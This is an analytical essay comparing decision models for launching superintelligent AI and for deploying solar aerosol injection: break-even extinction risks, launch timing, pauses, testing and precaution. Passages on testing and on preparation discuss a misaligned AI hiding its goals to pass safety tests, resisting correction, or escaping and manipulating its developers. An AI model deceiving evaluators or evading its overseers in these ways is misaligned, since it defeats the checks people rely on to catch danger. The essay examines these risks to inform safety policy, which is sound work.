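Most of the expected benefits of AI are economic, and people may not be willing to risk extinction for them. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of human extinction. He chose a very high growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and says the risk figure is made up.

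In the model, people should keep using the AI until they value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption, because yearly growth is ten times the yearly risk. An average American values a year of life at about $250,000 and consumes about $40,000 a year, a ratio of roughly six. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the ratio rises until it reaches ten and they should stop using the AI.

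How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit, so people use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33% risk of extinction. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, so they stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start in either case, because the ratio of growth to risk is then only five, and a year of life is already worth six years of consumption.

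Jones then turns to a single launch risk, which is closer to Bostrom's problem. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once. The table shows the highest launch risk worth taking if AI halves the death rate and if it doesn't.

| Curvature γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
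|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

If well-being has an upper limit, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because avoiding ordinary deaths and avoiding extinction both save years of life. So someone who expects AI to bring wealth but not longer lives should be far more cautious than Bostrom.

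Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When γ is 2 and consumption becomes infinite, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if death rates stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if they halve. Jones explains the increase with a world in which the same number of people are born each year. Doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population, so a planner who simply adds up well-being would accept a 50% risk of extinction to achieve it.

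These large numbers have the same weakness as Bostrom's, because Jones holds the death rate without AI at 1% forever and so counts all future progress against death as a benefit of AI. He also acknowledges that he treats the death of 10% of people as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, and that many people would disagree and want lower limits.

Growiec and Prettner object that he treats the danger as a single event. An AI could be well aligned at first and become dangerous later, for example if its actions had unforeseen side effects and it resisted correction. They prefer values of γ above 1, which match most estimates of how people behave. With those values, they find that a planner might choose not to develop such AI unless the risk could be eliminated. Their main formula includes consumption and humanity's survival but not longer individual lives, which partly explains why they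 are more cautious.

A high break-even risk doesn't justify tolerating risks that people could reduce. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI development will go ahead and that it carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. Valuing each American life at $10 million and giving no weight to future generations, he finds that optimal spending on reducing the risk is 15.8% of GDP a year. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, optimal spending averages 8.1%. It is zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk is very low or spending does little to reduce it.

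### Estimates of the risk

Estimates of the danger from AI range from almost zero to near certainty. Growiec and Prettner list several collected by the campaign group PauseAI. The AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the risk below 0.01%, and a group of forecasters with strong track records put it at 0.38%. Amodei has put it at 10% to 25%. Two pioneers of modern AI, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, have given about 20% and 50%, and Yudkowsky's figure is above 95%.

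Surveys and forecasts by larger groups fall towards the lower end. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and the average was above 10%. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. They warn that such forecasts are probably too optimistic, because forecasters who wrongly predict survival would not be alive to lose points for it.

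The estimates also describe different events. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a 75% estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It is for the chance of humans permanently losing control, not necessarily going extinct, if AI companies go at full speed from automating software engineering to building AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. The group expects that transition to take 18 months at full speed.

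Many published figures are not launch risks at all, because they include the chance that nobody builds the AI. Growiec and Prettner break the probability of doom into four parts:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the probability that AI able to do all valuable work arrives, p₂ that it then takes over the important decisions, p₃ that it is misaligned, and p₄ that an initially aligned AI cannot be corrected when its goals go wrong. If all four are 50%, the overall risk is 18.75%. But for a company about to launch such an AI, p₁ is 100%, which doubles the risk to 37.5%.

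Some of the disagreement comes from how people picture AI. Growiec and Prettner cite research that found two camps of experts, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees an uncontrollable agent. Averaging their answers would hide this dispute. But not every decision depends on which camp is right. A launch risk of 10% is well below Bostrom's break-even level, even with 3% discounting, as long as success reliably brings very long lives. In Jones's model with γ at 2, the same risk is too high if AI only makes people richer, but acceptable if it also halves the death rate.

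### The Faust parameter

In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that each person has a *Faust parameter*, the highest probability of extinction they would accept from continued AI development. He put his own at 2%, according to Häggström. He reasoned that many other things threaten humanity, and that the hope of AI saving people from them is worth that much risk. With eight billion people alive, a 2% risk of extinction means 160 million expected deaths. Häggström doesn't give his own figure, but says his is far below the present risk, which he thinks is at least 10%.

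The 2% limit can only apply to AI development as a whole. If every new model carried a 2% risk, the chance of surviving n releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below 50% at the 35th release. To keep the total risk of 35 releases at 2%, each one could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700. Several companies release models, so no company can treat the whole 2% as its own.

This calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If the main danger is a flaw that all the models share, the total risk could be much lower than 51%, because most releases would repeat the same risk instead of adding a new one. Surviving the early releases would then be some evidence that the flaw is absent, but only weak evidence, because we can't tell from a model too limited to take over what a more capable one would do.

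Counting releases can also be misleading, because a company could divide the same progress into many small updates. Gan separates the risk of operating a model, which grows with every month of use, from the risk of advancing to a more capable one, which depends on the size of the advance. Dividing progress into small updates would not increase the total risk of advancing, but slower progress would mean more months of operation. Risk also accumulates under a monthly limit. The AI Futures Project has suggested, as an example, that no company should create an existential risk of more than 1% a month. One company at that limit would create a risk of about 11% in a year, and five would together create a risk of about 45%.

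### If AI would also reduce other threats

Aaronson's argument depends on how much danger humanity faces from other causes. Suppose all that matters is whether humanity survives, and a successful launch would remove every other threat. The break-even risk then equals the probability of extinction from those threats. The Metaculus forecasts imply about 2% by 2100, which happens to match Aaronson's figure. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, as Growiec and Prettner report them, imply about 7%. If superintelligence only halved the other threats, Ord's figures would put the break-even risk at about 3.6%.

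In both sets of estimates, AI poses a greater risk than all other threats combined, at 3% for Metaculus and 10% for Ord. The risk from launching a superintelligence would be higher, because these figures include the possibility that nobody builds one. On these numbers, launching one to protect humanity from other threats would do more harm than good this century. The case for launching looks stronger over a longer period, since a 7% risk from other threats each century adds up to about 30% over 500 years. But 500 years would also give people many chances to find a safer way to launch.

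Other threats matter much less under the person-affecting standard. Ord's 7% is equivalent to less than 0.1% a year, compared with the 2.5% yearly death rate in Bostrom's model. It matters mainly after a successful launch, when people would otherwise live very long lives. If superintelligence cured ageing but left the other threats in place, life expectancy would be about 620 years instead of 1,400, and the break-even risk would be 94%.

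AI could also make some of these threats worse. Jones warns that someone could use an AI with superhuman software skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab. If weaker AI systems created such dangers and superintelligence could remove them, the break-even risk for launching superintelligence would rise, even though AI had caused the problem.

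## Choosing between acting now, waiting and preparing

Even when the launch risk is below the break-even level, waiting ten years may be better than acting now, because research could make the launch safer. But the background hazard accumulates during those years. A decision-maker therefore has to compare how quickly the launch risk is falling with how much harm each extra year of waiting does.

### Bostrom's timing rule

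Bostrom turns this comparison into a formula for superintelligence. Everyone faces a yearly risk of death m₀ before the launch and a much lower risk m₁ after a successful one. The launch risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, so after t years it is p = p₀e^(−rt). If the launch takes place after t years, the average remaining life expectancy of people now alive is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p)/m₁.

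The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1/m₁ years of life that follow success.

Suppose people postpone the launch by a short time dt. The launch becomes safer by rp·dt, which is worth (rp/m₁)dt years of life, and people also live through the delay itself, which adds dt. In return, each person has a chance m₀dt of dying in the meantime and losing an expected (1 − p)/m₁ years. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gains equal the loss:

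rp/m₁ + 1 = m₀(1 − p)/m₁.

Solving for p gives the launch risk at which to stop waiting:

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the launch risk is already below p*, launching at once is best.

Suppose m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400, as in Bostrom's figures, and the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Then r is −ln 0.9, or 0.105, and p* is 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19%. The risk falls to that level after ln(0.5/0.186)/0.105 years, or about 9.4 years. Waiting that long raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, so launching immediately, 9.4 years too early, would lower life expectancy by about 210 years. Launching 9.4 years too late would lower it by about 80.

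The length of the wait depends on how people value their lives. In Bostrom's tables, it rises to 11.3 years with 3% discounting, falls to 6.7 years if life after success is also twice as good, and goes back up to 8.4 years if each extra year of a long life counts for less than the one before.

The assumption of a constant death rate matters more. At 2.5% a year, about 21% of people now alive would die during a 9.4-year wait. The world's actual death rate is just under 0.8% a year, which implies about 7%. The model overstates the harm from the first years of waiting because most people now alive will die later than a constant 2.5% rate implies. With a death rate of 1% a year, which roughly allows for people getting older over the next two decades, the same formula gives a wait of about 17 years and an accepted risk of about 8%.

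The best date also differs from person to person. By the same formula, someone who can expect 60 more years of life should want to wait about 13 years, and someone who can expect 10 should want to wait about four months. Bostrom adds that poor and sick people have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, so a policy that prioritizes the worst-off should set an earlier launch date. This holds only if the worst-off would receive the new treatments.

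### The same calculation for humanity's survival

In the 2021 timing model that Bostrom cites, the aim is to maximise humanity's chance of survival instead of the life expectancy of people now alive. Let h be the yearly background hazard of extinction, and suppose that a successful launch removes it. A short delay now costs h(1 − p) and gains rp, so the launch risk at which to stop waiting is

p* = h/(h + r).

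If h were 0.1% a year and the other figures stayed the same, the accepted risk would fall from about 19% to about 0.9%, and the wait would grow from 9.4 years to about 38.

| Years waited | Launch risk | Life expectancy of people now alive | Humanity's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 700 years | 50% |
| 5 | 30% | 880 years | 70% |
| 9.4 | 19% | 910 years | 81% |
| 20 | 6% | 810 years | 92% |
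| 38 | 0.9% | 560 years | 95% |
| 100 | Below 0.01% | 150 years | 90% |

The starting risk and the rate of safety progress are the same under both standards, so the whole gap comes from the choice of standard. Under the person-affecting standard, a year of waiting means losing 2.5% of the people who count, while under the impersonal standard it carries a 0.1% chance of losing everything. From the tenth year to the thirty-eighth, someone who counts only existing people would consider the launch overdue, and someone who counts later generations would consider it premature.

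Nobody knows the value of h, so the 38 years are only an illustration. Toby Ord's estimate that threats other than AI carry a 7% risk this century would give a wait of about 41 years. If h were 1% a year, the wait would be about 17 years and the accepted risk about 9%. The calculation also gives no weight to individual deaths during the wait, which few people would accept.

Most people probably care about both existing people and later generations. A commenter on the online version of Bostrom's paper reran his model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, purely self-interested people would wait eight months, while those making the sacrifice would wait 11 years and still expect to live about 1,000 more years. The extra wait would reduce the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%, so even a modest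 concern for the future overturns the case for hurrying.

### Fast and slow safety progress

Under the person-affecting standard, launching early is best if safety research is progressing either very quickly or very slowly. Fast progress soon makes the risk acceptable, while with slow progress people would die during a wait that barely reduced the risk. The table shows the best wait under each standard, starting from a launch risk of 50% and again assuming an illustrative extinction hazard of 0.1% a year.

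| Yearly fall in launch risk | Wait for existing people | Wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | About 170 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | About 38 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | About 8 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | About 3 years |

With this starting risk, existing people should launch at once if the risk is falling by less than about 2.3% a year, and they should never wait more than about 9.6 years, however fast it is falling. The waits are longer when the starting risk is higher. If a launch were 99% likely to fail and safety research were making no progress at all, the best choice in Bostrom's model would be never to launch.

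The advice to hurry when progress is slow depends on the discount rate and the standard used to judge outcomes. With 3% discounting, the best wait at 1% progress rises from zero to 29 years, because the distant years that made a gamble attractive are worth much less. If the goal is humanity's survival, slow progress favours an early launch only if it is slower than about 0.1% a year, the same as the background hazard. Someone who argues for launching soon because safety research is going badly is relying on the person-affecting standard, even if they never mention it.

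### Pausing once the system exists

Safety research is unlikely to progress at a constant rate, so Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, the system does not exist yet, and researchers have to work with theory and weaker models. In the second, developers have built the system but have not deployed it widely. Researchers can then examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He expects a burst of progress at the start of this second phase, followed by diminishing returns.

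In his scenarios, the launch risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the second phase, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. The risk would fall by almost half in the first 1.3 years (1 − 0.3^0.3 × 0.75 = 48%).

Bostrom then calculates the best pause, assuming 3% discounting and a better life after success. If the first phase lasts five years and the risk falls by 10% a year, the best pause is about four months for a starting risk of 20%, 1.3 years for 50% and 4.5 years for 95%. Several of his recommended pauses end exactly when one of the assumed stages ends, because progress suddenly slows then. The reliability of those recommendations therefore depends on his guesses about how long each stage would last.

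The pause is also brief because Bostrom counts only people who already exist. His best pause is 1.3 years if the system already exists, the starting risk is 50%, and the middle stage brings 5% progress a year. If the goal were instead humanity's survival, with an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, the best pause would be about 78 years, most of it in the final stage.

The best length for the pause also depends on the background death rate. In Bostrom's model, if the system already existed with a starting risk of 80%, doubling the death rate would shorten the best pause from 6.3 years to 2.6. With a starting risk of 50%, if better medicine cut the death rate to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3. Reducing other dangers therefore justifies spending more time on safety research.

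He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning develop the system quickly, then pause before deploying it. In the five-year scenario with a 50% starting risk, the ideal would be to have the system immediately and pause for about four years, by which time the risk would be about 20%. But a developer might build the system quickly and then skip the pause, launching at a risk of 50%. That is worse than taking the full five years and launching without a pause, when the risk would be 30%. The model also assumes that hurrying leaves less time for safety research but does not otherwise make the system more dangerous.

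### If the system arrives soon

The value of a pause depends on when such AI arrives, and Bostrom takes that date as given. In June 2026 Amodei thought it would probably take one or two more years. Häggström reads Amodei's earlier essays as saying it could arrive as soon as late 2026, or a few years later. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 18 months covers only the last stage of development and assumes development at full speed.

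If these forecasts are roughly right, the first phase will be short. At 10% progress a year, two years would cut the launch risk by only 19%, compared with 48% during the first 1.3 years of a pause. If the system were 20 years away, the same rate of progress would cut the risk by 88% before the system arrived. In that scenario, Bostrom's best pause is never longer than about four months, even for a starting risk of 99%.

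If advanced AI arrives early, the pause therefore matters more and there is little to gain from racing. In Bostrom's model, AI arriving two years sooner would save at most about 5% of people now alive, or less than 2% at the actual death rate. Developers and governments would also have to agree on the conditions for a pause before they knew exactly when they would need it. Amodei and the AI Futures Project could both be wrong about the date, but preparing too early would do much less harm than preparing too late.

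### Tests that replace a fixed date

Bostrom also models a policy that sets out what to do after each possible test result, because a launch date chosen in advance can't be adjusted to what researchers learn in the meantime. The decision-maker starts out thinking the system's risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has reduced the risk by a fifth. The chance that a system fails a test equals its risk, so a system with an 80% risk fails 80% of the time.

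Ignoring progress between tests, passing one test would lower the average risk estimate from 50% to about 20%, and passing a second would lower it to about 12%. Failing the first test would instead raise it to about 80%. Such tests are good at identifying terrible systems but poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one.

Testing can shorten or lengthen the wait. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the average pause doubles from 1.5 years to 3 and the average risk at launch falls from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, the pause shrinks from 6.3 years to 4.2 and the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. The added risk is worthwhile in his model because people get the benefits two years sooner.

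These results assume that a dangerous system cannot cheat. Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence would probably understand its situation well enough to hide its goals or its full intelligence. He says growing evidence, including research by Anthropic, suggests that current systems are already developing this kind of awareness.

Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a safe one always passes. If a dangerous system passes 10% of the time, one pass lowers the probability of danger from 50% to 9%. If a dangerous system can recognise tests and so passes 80% of the time, one pass lowers the probability only to 44%. Further tests may not help, because a deception that works once may work every time. A failure would still be strong evidence of danger, so developers should treat it as a reason to stop. Before launching a system that passes, they also need evidence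 that does not depend on its behaviour, such as an understanding of its internal workings.

Tests are also useless if nobody acts on the results, as Bostrom himself points out. He notes that the leading developers are only a few months ahead of their competitors. A company with a three-month lead could spend it on safety work without falling behind, which would cut the risk by about 26% on his most optimistic assumptions. A longer pause would require its rivals to stop too.

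Decision-makers could launch too early, but they could also postpone the launch forever. Bostrom compares those who keep postponing to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but that a single dominant developer or an international body could delay indefinitely. A written policy can guard against both mistakes if it names the results that would stop a launch, the people who judge them and the evidence that would end the pause. Pauses can also have harmful side effects, so a policy that looks best in the model may not be best in practice.

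### Starting aerosol injection gradually

A government considering aerosol injection can begin with a very small amount, so it does not have to choose a single launch date. In 2015 David Keith and the climate scientist Douglas MacMartin proposed a deployment that would be moderate, temporary and responsive. It would offset only half of the further growth in the warming effect of human activity. Operators would plan from the start to end it, and would adjust it as they learned more.

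Under current policies, the world is likely to warm by about 0.018°C a year on average for the rest of this century. Halving that rate would mean adding about 0.009°C of cooling each year, or just under 0.1°C after ten years. By Lee and colleagues' estimate, cooling the world by that much would take about a million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. Parker and Irvine thought stopping a programme of this size would cause no significant termination shock, so a government could abandon it at any point in the first decade. After 50 years, the programme would mask about 0.45°C of warming, and operators would have to phase it out slowly.

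The gradual approach dates back to at least 2009, when *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (Blackstock, Battisti and colleagues) divided research into laboratory and computer studies, field experiments, and monitored deployment. Each stage would produce more useful data than the last but carry more risk. The paper recommended designing any system so that operators could test it at a small scale, expand it gradually, and reverse its effects within a few years.

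Gradual deployment limits the damage from a mistake, but it doesn't reveal every mistake quickly. Soon after deployment begins, instruments could measure how large the particles grow, where they spread and how they affect ozone. Changes in temperature and rainfall are much harder to separate from natural variation. The Royal Society warns that detecting them could take decades, and such a delay is most likely with a small programme. By the time the evidence is clear, the programme may have become much larger.

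Starting at a larger scale could give operators clearer evidence, but at greater risk. The cooling after Pinatubo does not show that this would be safe. Blackstock and colleagues point out that the eruption was brief and that the oceans, which take years to cool, absorbed much of its effect. The climate could respond differently to a smaller layer of particles maintained for decades.

Another strategy is to hold the technology in reserve for a climate emergency, which Blackstock and colleagues define as severe harm arriving too fast for emission cuts to prevent most of it. Cutting emissions would take decades to make much difference, whereas particles could cool the planet in less than a year. But an emergency programme would have to be large and fast, so governments would give up the advantages of starting gradually just when a mistake would do the most harm. Blackstock and colleagues considered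 large-scale deployment in the near term "extraordinarily risky". Scientists have learned a great deal since, but no one has tested a system at close to full scale.

### What small field experiments can reveal

Researchers study aerosol injection almost entirely with climate models. The models cannot simulate every particle, so they use simplified formulas for small-scale processes, such as how droplets form and stick together. These formulas differ between models, which is one reason for the disagreements over side effects. O'Loughlin and Visioni argue in *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?* that outdoor experiments can improve some of these formulas but cannot settle most questions about the global climate.

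For example, a balloon could release a few hundred grams of alumina, a possible alternative to sulphate, so that researchers could measure its effects on atmospheric chemistry and improve estimates of ozone loss. Laboratory tests may not be enough because stratospheric conditions are hard to reproduce indoors.

O'Loughlin and Visioni imagine a larger experiment in which aircraft would release 1,000 kg of sulphur dioxide over a polar region using three different methods, to find out how well each plume spreads. By comparison, the 2014 Holuhraun eruption in Iceland released more than 100,000 kg of sulphate in a few hours, though lower in the atmosphere. The experiment would use about a ten-millionth of the amount needed each year for 1°C of cooling. It could help researchers estimate how much material a full programme would need. It could not show how such a programme would affect monsoons,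 because the experiment would change the climate too little to affect them.

O'Loughlin and Visioni choose between experiments by first ranking each uncertainty by how likely scientists are to be wrong and how bad the consequences would be. By this measure, the effect of a new material on ozone deserves attention, but releasing sulphate above low clouds to imitate particles sinking from the stratosphere does not. Such a release would be unlikely to change the overall picture, and small volcanic eruptions can already provide evidence. They also say that an experiment should be rigorous and safe, that researchers should be open about its purpose, and that climate modellers should be likely to use the results.

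The climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann object to such trials. In a 2025 letter to *The Guardian*, which O’Loughlin and Visioni quote, they complained that a British research programme had not shown that field trials could answer the important questions about a sustained global deployment. They also feared that even small trials could develop technology that others might use recklessly.

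O’Loughlin and Visioni reply that the experiments have the narrower purpose of improving the models scientists use to study those large questions. This answers the first complaint, as long as nobody presents a successful small trial as proof that deployment is safe. Their answer to the second is weaker. They distinguish scientific experiments from feasibility tests, such as finding out how high an aircraft can fly, and defend only the experiments. Yet their 1,000 kg example would also show which release method works best, which would help anyone planning a deployment. An experiment on ozone chemistry is easier to defend, because it could reveal a reason not to deploy.

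### The value of keeping an option open

Preparing without committing is worthwhile if it lets people make a better decision later. The benefit of being able to decide with more information is called option value.

Suppose an intervention has a 40% chance of being 10 units better than doing nothing and a 60% chance of being 10 units worse. Intervening now has an expected value of −2 units, so doing nothing is better. If research and preparation reveal which outcome would occur, at a loss of 1 unit, people can intervene only when it would help, and preparing has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 − 1, or 3 units.

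Much of that value disappears if the research is unreliable. If it gives the right answer 80% of the time, preparing is worth 1 unit, and at 70% it is worth nothing. Even with perfect research, preparing is a mistake if there is more than a 50% chance that people would go ahead with the intervention whatever the research showed.

Preparation also has to begin years before it is needed, because the aircraft and infrastructure for aerosol injection could take a decade or more to develop. Under current policies, the world would warm by almost 0.2°C in that time. A government that puts off all preparation until an emergency won't have the option when it first needs it. But it can start with monitoring, modelling and experiments that might rule out the idea, and delay buying expensive equipment until the evidence improves.

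Keeping a superintelligence ready but undeployed is more dangerous than keeping an aircraft in a hangar, because a misaligned AI might escape or manipulate its developers before anyone decides to deploy it. Building the system to study it could therefore carry part of the launch risk. Bostrom's two-phase model leaves out this possibility. If half of a 50% launch risk came from building and testing the system, no pause after that point could bring the total below 25%. To reduce the risk further, some of the waiting would have to come earlier, while developers are still working with systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. They could use that time to improve alignment methods, security and ways of inspecting a model.

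### Inaction can be irreversible too

Waiting can cause permanent losses, although people often favour it because they can still act later and may be unable to undo an intervention. At the present death rate, nearly 600 million people would die during a 9.4-year delay to superintelligence, and a later success would not bring them back. Aerosols released after a delay could bring the temperature back down, but they could not restore an extinct species or quickly rebuild an ice sheet.

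Such losses count in favour of acting only if the intervention would have prevented them, which is very uncertain for climate tipping points. A short delay would also probably do modest harm. Starting the gradual programme ten years later would leave the world almost 0.1°C warmer at any given time, which would mean up to about 40,000 extra deaths a year by Harding and colleagues' central estimate, though their uncertainty range includes fewer deaths in the warmer world. A decade of research could easily be worth that harm if it prevented a badly designed programme. The case for waiting would weaken with strong evidence that a particular ice sheet was close to collapse and that cooling could save it.

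For superintelligence, the losses from delay and from a failed launch are less evenly matched. Everyone who dies during a delay loses any chance of a longer life, and under the person-affecting standard their deaths count as heavily as deaths caused by a failed launch. Under the impersonal standard, humanity can still try again after a delay but not after extinction. The exceptions are a catastrophe from another cause during the wait, which the background hazard already covers, and a temporary pause that becomes a permanent ban, which worries Bostrom. If a pause had a 5% chance of becoming permanent, and never building superintelligence were as bad as extinction, a pause that began at a launch risk of 50% would have to bring the risk below about 47% to be worthwhile. The reduction needed would be even smaller for anyone who values a world without superintelligence, where billions of people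 could still live good lives.

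## Deciding when the probabilities are unknown

The break-even formula and the timing rules both require an estimate of the launch risk. Published estimates for AI differ enormously, and nobody has a credible figure for the chance that a war would permanently ground the aircraft in an aerosol programme. Decisions about launching either one therefore involve deep uncertainty.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) traces the idea that some probabilities cannot be calculated to the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, who both argued for it in 1921. Sunstein distinguishes several degrees of this uncertainty. Under bounded uncertainty, people know only that a probability lies between, say, 1% and 5%. Under pure uncertainty, they cannot set any limits on the probability. Under ignorance, they don't know what kinds of harm are possible.

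Some economists, including Milton Friedman, denied that probabilities are ever impossible to assign, because everyone who makes a choice acts as if they had assigned them. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers, and that this does not make the implied probabilities accurate. But he thinks pure uncertainty is rare, because regulators can usually set upper and lower limits on the probabilities.

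### Three rules that can disagree

Suppose a patient has a disease that may be mild or severe, and doctors offer a cure that may be safe or harmful. Health ranges from −100 (death) to 0 (full health). A safe cure returns the patient to 0, while a harmful one leaves the disease untreated and takes away another 30 points.

| | Cure safe, disease mild | Cure safe, disease severe | Cure harmful, disease mild | Cure harmful, disease severe |
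|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene | 0 | 0 | −40 | −100 |
| Refrain | −10 | −70 | −10 | −70 |

To use expected value, the patient has to put a probability on each column. If all four are equally likely, intervening is worth −35 and refraining −40, so the patient should take the cure. If the disease has only a 10% chance of being severe, and the cure still has an even chance of being harmful, intervening is worth −23 and refraining −16, so the patient should refuse it.

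People who know nothing about the probabilities sometimes treat every possibility as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, and the example shows why. If doctors listed heart damage and liver damage as separate harms from the cure, counting each possibility as equally likely would raise the assumed chance of harm from one half to two thirds. Intervening would then be worth −47, and the patient should refuse, although nobody has learned anything new about the cure.

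Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case, which requires no probabilities. The worst result is −100 with the cure and −70 without it, so a patient following maximin doesn't take the cure.

Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. If the cure is harmful, a patient who took it ends up 30 points worse off than they could have been. If the cure is safe and the disease severe, a patient who refused it ends up 70 points worse off. Because 30 is less than 70, the rule favors taking the cure.

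The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a similar conflict in an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail. The chemical would also harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst case is −17 with the chemical and −12 without it, so maximin favours doing nothing. The largest regret is 5 with the chemical and 7 without it, so minimax regret favours adding it. Hansson considers doing nothing the cautious choice, but Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives weight to the benefits people would give up.

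Both rules can lead to strange choices. Sunstein imagines a technology that could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. Under maximin, a government should ban it to avoid the small loss. Under minimax regret, adding an option nobody wants can change the result. Suppose doctors also offer the patient a second drug, which fully cures anyone the first would harm and kills everyone else. The largest regret from taking the first cure rises to 100, because the second drug might have worked perfectly, while the largest regret from refusing treatment stays at 70. Under minimax regret, the patient should now refuse the first cure.

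Maximin may not help decide whether to launch a superintelligence, because if another threat could also wipe out humanity, extinction is the worst case either way. Minimax regret does give an answer, but it depends on whose lives count. On Bostrom's figures, refusing a safe launch forever would deprive each living person of 1,360 years of life, while a failed launch would deprive them of 40, so the rule favors launching if only existing people count. If later generations count too, it favors waiting, because a failed launch could destroy the whole human future and a delay loses only part of it.

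People disagree about whether the worst case with aerosol injection is worse than the worst case without it. McKinnon argues that the governance of solar geoengineering should start from worst cases, above all termination shock. But going without injection also has a worst case, which is runaway warming with no means of cooling the planet.

### The precautionary principle

Many governments have promised to follow a precautionary principle when the science is uncertain. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment includes a weak version, under which governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. In 1998, scientists, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread in the United States proposed a stronger version. They wanted governments to take precautions whenever an activity threatens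 health or the environment, and the activity's supporters to bear the burden of proof.

Sunstein (2003) objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Regulation and inaction can each create risks, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids both. For example, it would forbid starting aerosol injection because that could lead to a termination shock, and it would also forbid refusing to start because the climate could then cross tipping points.

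In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel describes a dilemma that critics pose for the principle. They call the weak version trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and the strong version incoherent, since it can also forbid the precautions it requires. One common reply is to ignore any threat whose evidence falls below a fixed threshold. Steel points out that this does not help when the evidence for a precaution's harmful side effects also passes the threshold.

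European Union law avoids the paralysis by using the precautionary principle mainly to regulate how officials reach decisions. Davies and Vinders (2025), in *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle, and the Search For Climate Safety*, conclude that EU officials must survey the scientific evidence on the risks of both action and inaction before they decide, and must review the decision as the evidence changes. Both a permanent ban on geoengineering and an irrevocable commitment to it would therefore be unlawful. Davies and Vinders criticise expert reports for the European Commission that examined the dangers of solar geoengineering but not the danger of being unprepared if emission cuts fail.

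This reading prevents one-sided analysis, but it leaves officials wide discretion over which risks to accept. Two philosophers have tried to make the principle more decisive.

### Gardiner's conditions

Stephen Gardiner limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, adapting an argument by the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
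3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

He illustrates the idea with two gambles. In the first, a person either wins $100 or gets shot. In the second, the person either wins $50 or gets a slap on the wrist. Without knowing the probabilities, almost everyone would choose the second, because an extra $50 is not worth the chance of being shot.

Gardiner thinks climate change plausibly meets his conditions, because stabilising emissions would be expensive but manageable. Sunstein replies that very rapid cuts could raise energy prices and increase poverty, so people would care about what they gave up. The conditions fit aerosol injection even less well. Neither a ban nor a large programme guarantees an acceptable minimum, since either could end in catastrophe. Choosing a small programme over a large one would avoid the worst termination shocks, but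 it could mean many more deaths from heat, which people would care about preventing.

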